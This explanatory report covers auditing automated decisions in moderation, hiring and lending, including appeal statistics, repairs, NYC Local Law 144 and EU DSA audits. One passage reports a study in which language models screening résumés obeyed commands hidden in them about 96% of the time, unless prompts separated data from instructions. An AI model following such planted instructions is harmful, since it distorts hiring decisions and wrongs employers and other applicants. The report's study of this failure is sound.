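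To estimate the error rate of all decisions, the auditor needs a random sample of the uncontested ones. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts. Users contest 50,000 removals and the platform reverses 15,000. Trained reviewers then judge 1,000 of the 950,000 uncontested removals without knowing what the platform decided, and find that 40, or 4%, should have stayed up. That implies about 38,000 wrongful removals among the uncontested ones. If the platform judged every appeal correctly, the total is 53,000, an error rate of 5.3%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points, and more than two thirds of the wrongful removals were never appealed. To check that assumption, the auditor should also review a sample of both granted and refused appeals.

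Appeals data can also mislead auditors about which groups suffer the most errors. A platform might wrongly remove 1,000 posts from each of two groups. If one group appeals 40% of the removals, the other appeals 10%, and every appeal succeeds, the platform will reverse 400 removals for the first group and 100 for the second. The second group will then appear to suffer far fewer errors.

Figures from outside bodies come from an even narrower selection of cases. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 83 of TikTok's removals between April 2025 and March 2026 and overturned 41. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation in late 2025. Both figures could be right, because almost none of the people whose posts TikTok removes take the case to an outside body. Across all platforms and types of dispute, the centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. The figure would rise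 to 88% if it included the 7,378 cases that the centre decided for the user because the platform had not supplied the content, but the increase would mostly reflect missing records.

Rejected job applicants and borrowers often have nothing comparable. Regulation B requires US lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but not to reconsider it. The rights to human review in the GDPR and Colorado's law help only people who know about the decision and ask for review.

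An employer can gather some of the missing evidence by sending a random sample of rejected applicants the facts the software extracted from their résumés and asking for corrections. Some applicants won't reply, so an employee should check the extracted facts against those applicants' résumés.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What speaks for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the step | It ends the harm at once, before anyone knows the cause | Work piles up, or staff turn to an unapproved chatbot |
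| Remove an input | It is easy to explain and cheap if the input predicts nothing useful | Another input carries the same information |
| Change the threshold | The auditor can predict the effect from past scores | Fewer errors of one kind mean more of another |
| Change the prompt | It takes minutes and is easy to undo | It may do little, as fairness instructions did in the mortgage experiment, or alter other outputs |
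| Change the model | It can cure a fault that no prompt reaches | The new model may lean the other way, and old pass marks may no longer fit |
| Limit the output to advice | The organisation keeps the information, and a person takes the decision | Reviewers adopt the advice |

When an error can make someone lose their home or income and nobody yet knows its cause, the organisation should first stop using the model. It should also check what will replace the model, because the manual process may be slower and just as biased.

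Changing a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases another. In the earlier example, a bank's fraud flag froze 180 accounts a month, 45 of them belonging to innocent customers. A stricter threshold might cut the freezes to 120 and the innocent customers to 15, but the number of real frauds stopped would fall from 135 to 105. The bank has to decide whether sparing 30 innocent customers a month is worth missing 30 more frauds. Giving each group its own threshold could equalise the results, but US law forbids employers to use different pass marks by race or sex.

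Limiting the output to advice only works if somebody looks at every case. A hiring ranking determines the outcome for every applicant whose file the recruiter never opens, even though Gray and Rice class such rankings as advice that leaves the decision to a human. The fraud flag is better suited to this limit, because one employee has time to check every case. A thief could empty an account while the case waits, so the bank might hold the suspicious payment and leave the rest of the account open.

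Where there are too many cases for this, the organisation must choose which ones people see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every case turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises, that people who watch only for exceptions become less vigilant, and that people who review only totals are late to notice harm to individuals. It recommends combining the three approaches according to the stakes. HIIG, a German research institute that studies the internet and society, finds that human judgement in lending is most necessary when a case is ambiguous, which is a good reason to send borderline applications to experienced staff. Those staff also need a random sample of the apparently clear applications, because otherwise they will never see the ones where the model is confidently wrong.

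Reviewers also need guidance on when to override. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for better guidance, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which draws on the same study, recommends providing it. It also suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

After any repair, the auditor should rerun the test that found the harm, using new cases, and rerun the tests that the system had passed.

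### Reconsidering people already harmed

A repair protects future applicants but does not help those the fault has already affected. The organisation should first suspend deletion of relevant records, then establish when the fault began, which is often the day of a model update or prompt change rather than the day of the first complaint.

Suppose an employer rejects 9,000 applicants a month, and its software misread professional licences for six months. The employer runs all 54,000 rejected applications through the repaired system, and 1,200 get a different result. People who did not handle the original cases review those 1,200 without seeing the first decision. They also check a random 300 of the other 52,800, because the repaired system may have its own faults. Even if they find no errors in the 300, up to about 1% of the 52,800, or 528 people, could still have the wrong result.

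The organisation should choose which cases to reopen by whether the fault affected them, not by the person's race or sex. If the software misread some people's licences, the organisation should review all of their cases again, because reopening cases for only one group could itself be discrimination. It should not wait for people to come forward, since most do not know that anything went wrong.

The available remedies depend on the decision. A lender can reopen the application on the original terms, refund excess interest and correct anything it told a credit bureau. An employer usually can't give back a job that someone else now holds, but it can offer an interview for the next similar vacancy. A platform can restore a post, but it must also remove the penalty from the user's record, or an error it has already admitted could count towards a later suspension. Appeals Centre Europe found that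 a Romanian user's post had not broken TikTok's rules on hate speech, and recommended that TikTok restore it and delete the "strike" against the account. TikTok did both.

The letter to each person should state what went wrong, what has changed and whom to contact. A month later, the auditor should check a sample of the corrections, because an automatic update can copy the old error back from another database.

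### When to test again

Roy and colleagues argue that test results apply to the whole combination of model, prompt, rules and output format. A change to any of these can therefore make the results obsolete. In their experiment, prompts that distinguished résumé text from instructions more clearly cut how often the models followed commands hidden in résumés from about 96% to below 6%. Someone tidying up a prompt could remove that protection without changing what the prompt says about hiring.

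A workable rule is that no changed system handles real cases until it has passed the tests the old one passed. If the deployer discovers a change only after it has taken effect, people make the decisions until the tests are complete. Even if nothing seems to have changed, the deployer repeats all the tests every year.

| Change | How the deployer notices | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Vendor's notice, or the version number in the log | Everything, including the reviewers |
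| Prompt | Saved copies of each version, with dates | Accuracy, matched pairs and stated reasons |
| Population | Monthly comparison with the people in the last audit, by region, language and type of job or loan | Accuracy and disparities in real decisions |
| Vendor settings | Weekly export of thresholds and active features | The step concerned and every later one |

The deployer can't test a population shift in advance, so it should run a new test as soon as it notices one. To catch unannounced changes by the vendor, the deployer can send the same 200 invented cases every week and count how many decisions differ from the original ones. If 4% normally differ because of random variation, about eight will differ in a typical week. An alarm set at 17 differing decisions would go off by chance less than once in five years, on average.

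For each real case, the log should record the original input, because nobody can rerun the case without it. It should also record the model version, the prompt, the settings and the output exactly as the reviewer saw it, followed by the reviewer's decision, the time taken, the reason for any override, and the result of any appeal or correction.

The GDPR, however, lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and a log of résumés or bank statements does serious damage if it leaks. Time records are also a form of monitoring, so reviewers should know about them. The deployer can store data on race or health separately, restrict access, and delete the full files once the legal retention periods and the deadlines for challenges have passed. After that, it can keep totals, along with the prompts, settings and invented test cases, which contain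 no personal data.

Deployers need to set the deletion date and the audit schedule together. If a deployer audits once a year but deletes applications after six months, it may discover a fault and be unable to find half of the people the fault harmed.

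## Choosing an auditor and judging an audit report

A deployer's own staff can run most of the tests described so far, and they are probably the only people who will repeat them every week. But a regulator or a rejected applicant has little reason to trust an organisation's account of itself. An outside auditor can give a more trustworthy account if the auditor sees enough of the system to find its faults and is free to report them. New York City and EU laws both require outside audits, but many of the early reports gave readers very little information.

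### Internal, hired and uninvited auditors

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: employees who did not build or run the system | Usually the best, including logs, prompts and settings | Weak, because the deployer controls their pay and careers | The deployer decides |
| Hired: a firm that the deployer or vendor pays | Whatever the client agrees to provide | Partial, because the client picks the firm and can replace it | Whatever the contract allows or the law requires, often only a summary |
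| Uninvited: researchers, journalists and campaign groups | Public documents, and tests they can run from outside | Strong, though they have funders and opinions of their own | Nearly complete |

The auditors with the best access are usually the least independent. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some hiring tools, and the city's final rule bars employees of the employer or the vendor from acting as the independent auditor. At a hearing held by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, a witness argued that a company's own experts are often the best auditors because they know its systems, as long as they had no part in developing or using the tool. The witness was probably right about expertise, but an employee who finds a serious fault in an expensive tool has to report it to the people who bought it.

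Hired auditors depend on their clients for data. Firms that audit under the New York law described trouble getting the data they needed, according to research by Groves and colleagues that Gerchick and colleagues summarise. Uninvited auditors have even less access. Gerchick's team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours searching for audits that the law tells employers to post conspicuously. One report disappeared from the web before the team saved a proper copy.

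A deployer can use internal staff to repeat tests often, a hired firm to check the raw log once a year, and outside researchers to submit test applications if the deployer's terms of use permit it. The contract with the hired firm should set a fee that doesn't depend on the result, guarantee the firm access to individual cases, and let it correct the client in public if the client misdescribes the findings. HireVue's press release about its audit shows the need for that right of correction.

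### What New York City's law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from screening people with a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law applies to hiring and promotion for jobs based at least partly in a New York City office, and to remote jobs attached to one. It also applies to any employment agency in the city.

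The auditor must at least calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must then post a summary with the audit date, the data source, the figures for each group and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for six months after last using it.

At least ten business days before using the tool, employers must tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications it will assess. Applicants can ask for an alternative process, but under the final rule employers need not provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes a right to opt out by making this request.

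Local Law 144 does not require an audit to cover age or disability. The audit also does not have to test whether the tool picks good workers, or whether the rest of the hiring process undoes or worsens the tool's effects. In an example in the city's rules, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 16 Hispanic men, 12 score above the median, compared with 3 of 12 Asian women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under the law, an employer could publish that result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

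The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year would owe at most $546,500, plus penalties for missing notices.

### Who decides whether the law applies

In practice, the employer decides whether the law applies, because a model's score that is combined with other criteria usually brings a tool under the law only if it outweighs each of them. Suppose an employer gives the score 50% of the weight and a recruiter's rating the other 50%. The tool is probably exempt because the two weights are equal, even though a low score could rule out almost any applicant. If the employer splits the recruiter's half into two ratings of 25% each, the law applies, although the model has as much influence as before.

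Searches for people who have not applied are also exempt, so the law would not cover software like Jobindex's, which recommends people for recruiters to contact. It is less clear whether the law covers résumé summaries written by a language model, because the rules give scores, tags, recommendations and rankings as examples of covered outputs, and a summary may be none of these.

Few audits have appeared. About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported finding results from only five companies. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 separate audits. The organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 used applicant-tracking software. The difference is very large, although the law does not cover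 all such software and not all of those companies hire in New York.

*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Others may have decided their tools were exempt, and some were probably breaking the law. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell which of these explanations applies. Wright and colleagues, whose study Gerchick and colleagues summarise, call this "null compliance". A law could largely prevent this uncertainty by requiring every employer that uses screening software to file either an audit or a short explanation of why it needs none.

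The same freedom makes the published results hard to interpret. An employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool, or give it less weight in the decision, before publishing the audit. Published audits may therefore make the tools in use look better than they are.

### What the published audits contain

Two accurate summaries of these audits can give opposite impressions. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in 13 reports were above 0.80. In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80. Much of the difference arises because Wright's team counted ratios and Gerchick's team counted audits. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.80, there is a 56% chance that at least one will.

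Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. The law requires comparing each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio that did. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If three groups pass at 50%, 42% and 36%, the correct ratio for the last group is 0.72. Dividing by 42% instead gives 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule.

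The weakest audits did not use data from real applicants. The city forbids auditors to infer race or sex from names and addresses, so an employer that never asked for this information may have too little data. It may then use invented test data, for which the city sets no requirements. About 16% of the reports did so. Some audits generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores were unrelated to race or sex. Such an audit will show near equality between large groups regardless of how the real tool behaves.

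Gerchick and colleagues also could not find the date a tool was first used in 86% of audits, or the job it was used for in 62%. Yet some companies made sweeping claims. One report based entirely on test data marked every result green, for "clear". Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, sometimes when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

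### The state's review of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and conducted the audits behind a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

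The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. One company may account for several of these. Because all 32 companies had published something, the review could not count companies that should have published an audit and did not, and those may be the more serious offenders.

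The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's public helpline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Since few applicants know which tools an employer used, a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

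The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the handling of complaints, check that employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why people rarely complain, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

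The department has since got a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list their hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

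These changes make enforcement more likely, but they do not show that the city now checks audits well. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation still wrote that enforcement would become stricter if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. Employers should prepare for an inspection, but applicants should not assume that anyone has inspected the audit on an employer's website.

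### What EU auditors must conclude

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) goes much further than the New York law. The largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to the relevant data. The auditor judges whether the platform met each of its duties under the Act, and the opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out or justify not doing so.

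The Act also has stricter rules on independence, though the platform still chooses the auditor. An auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

The duties that matter most to moderated users are among the hardest to audit. Article 34 requires platforms to assess "systemic" risks, including risks to fundamental rights from how they moderate content. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, but neither article sets a limit on wrongful removals.

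Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews the first round of 19 audit reports, published in late 2024. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them. Most opinions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive or positive with comments. The auditors mainly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risk, linked each risk to a response and kept the right records. Platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. At least three auditors, for example, recommended clearer policies on when an assessment is needed, but did not say whether any past launch should have had one.

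A platform with a well-documented moderation process could pass an audit of that process while wrongly removing thousands of posts. Checking the process is still useful, because a platform that never considered a risk is unlikely to have reduced it.

### Missing opinions and X's change of auditor

The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on some of these duties because the European Commission was already investigating the platforms. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms. The stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

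The first reason is weak, because an auditor can limit an opinion to the evidence available and describe what is missing. The fear of liability is more understandable, but it leaves the public without an independent view of the platforms that most need one, possibly for years while investigations and appeals continue. Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the Act permits auditors to withhold opinions for this reason. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts the practice.

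One auditor, FTI Consulting, did give opinions during an investigation. It audited X and was the only firm in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed the effects of its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed but did not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for assessing this policy only as a way to reduce risk, when it can also create risks.

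X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the rules were unclear and that the Commission might reach different conclusions. For the second round, published in late November 2025, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

The change does not prove that X wanted a less critical auditor. Companies are allowed to change auditors, some EU rules require them to, and AliExpress also changed its auditor. Whatever the motive, readers could no longer learn from the audit whether X had repaired the faults that FTI found. Other auditors could also see that the only firm to give negative opinions on systemic risk no longer had the client. To reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient, a law could let the regulator choose the auditor, or require a platform that changes auditors to have the new one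 report on every unresolved finding. The first two rounds of reports were published in late 2024 and late 2025, and a third is due about now, so the latest reports are worth checking.

### How auditors tested the algorithms

Some duties under the Digital Services Act concern how software behaves, which auditors cannot establish by reviewing policies. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how auditors tested three such duties in the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

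| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that users could find and change the settings | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show no adverts based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figure | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
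| Target no adverts using sensitive data such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on a contract that made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested a filter that blocks adverts containing forbidden keywords |

None of the advertising tests would detect a proxy. An advertiser might reach people with a particular illness by combining permitted interests, without selecting a health category or typing a forbidden word.

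The auditors used a general standard, ISAE 3000, whose methods come largely from financial auditing. Auditors using these methods inspect documents, watch procedures, question staff, seek confirmation from others and repeat some checks themselves. The methods suit controls that stay the same until somebody changes them. A recommendation system retrains on new data, so a check it passes in March may not show how it behaves in June.

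Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also create test accounts, make them behave like different kinds of user and record what the platform shows them. As an example of what this can find, they cite earlier research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only read TikTok's description of the feature would have missed this.

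The researchers also found that auditors who admitted the limits of a test tended to reach less favourable conclusions than those who claimed success without showing evidence. This pattern would reward auditors for being vague, but it rests on only four reports, two of them nearly identical. The researchers read only the public versions, and confidential annexes may describe better tests. However, people outside the Commission and the platform cannot see those annexes, so any tests described there give them no grounds for accepting the published conclusions.

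### Questions for any audit report

A reader should ask how small a gap an audit could have detected. The "culture fit" example in New York City's rules has 92 men and 76 women, of whom 54.3% and 44.7% score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from women about 5 percentage points ahead to women about 25 points behind. With so few people, the gap would have to be at least about 22 points, such as 60% of men against 38% of women, for an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The city requires neither calculation, so a reader has to do them or ask the auditor for them.

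The table applies this question and six others to a published audit report from Burlington, an American discount chain. DCI Consulting Group audited a HireVue hiring tool for the report, which Gerchick and colleagues discuss.

| Question | A useful answer | Burlington's report |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision points did the audit cover? | Every step where a model affects the outcome, with a reason for each omission | It covers a HireVue tool; the law does not require an audit of the whole hiring process |
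| Whose data did the auditor use? | The deployer's own cases, with dates and the number of people of unknown group | Probably shared, because its results match those in other employers' reports |
| Which version and settings? | The exact model version, prompt and pass mark in live use | It gives results at several pass marks, so a reader needs to know which one Burlington used for each job |
| What size of effect could the audit have detected? | The smallest gap it would reliably find for each group | Shared data can reveal a small average gap across employers but still hide a large one at Burlington |
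| Who chose and paid the auditor? | The client's name, the terms of the fee and any other work for the client | The law lets either the employer or the vendor arrange the audit, so the reader should ask which did |
| What did anyone withhold? | A list of refused requests and unpublished results | The law requires only a summary |
| What changed afterwards? | Each fault, its repair and the result of a new test | The law requires no change |

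The other employers with matching results include JetBlue, Citizens and Pfizer. Gerchick and colleagues could not establish why the results matched, and the law allows employers to share data for an audit. Nothing in their account suggests that the HireVue tool discriminates or that Burlington broke the law. But a rejected applicant could not rely on the audit report to learn how the tool treated people who applied to Burlington. The applicant's lawyer or a regulator should first ask for the impact ratios for Burlington's own applicants, calculated at the pass mark it used for that job.
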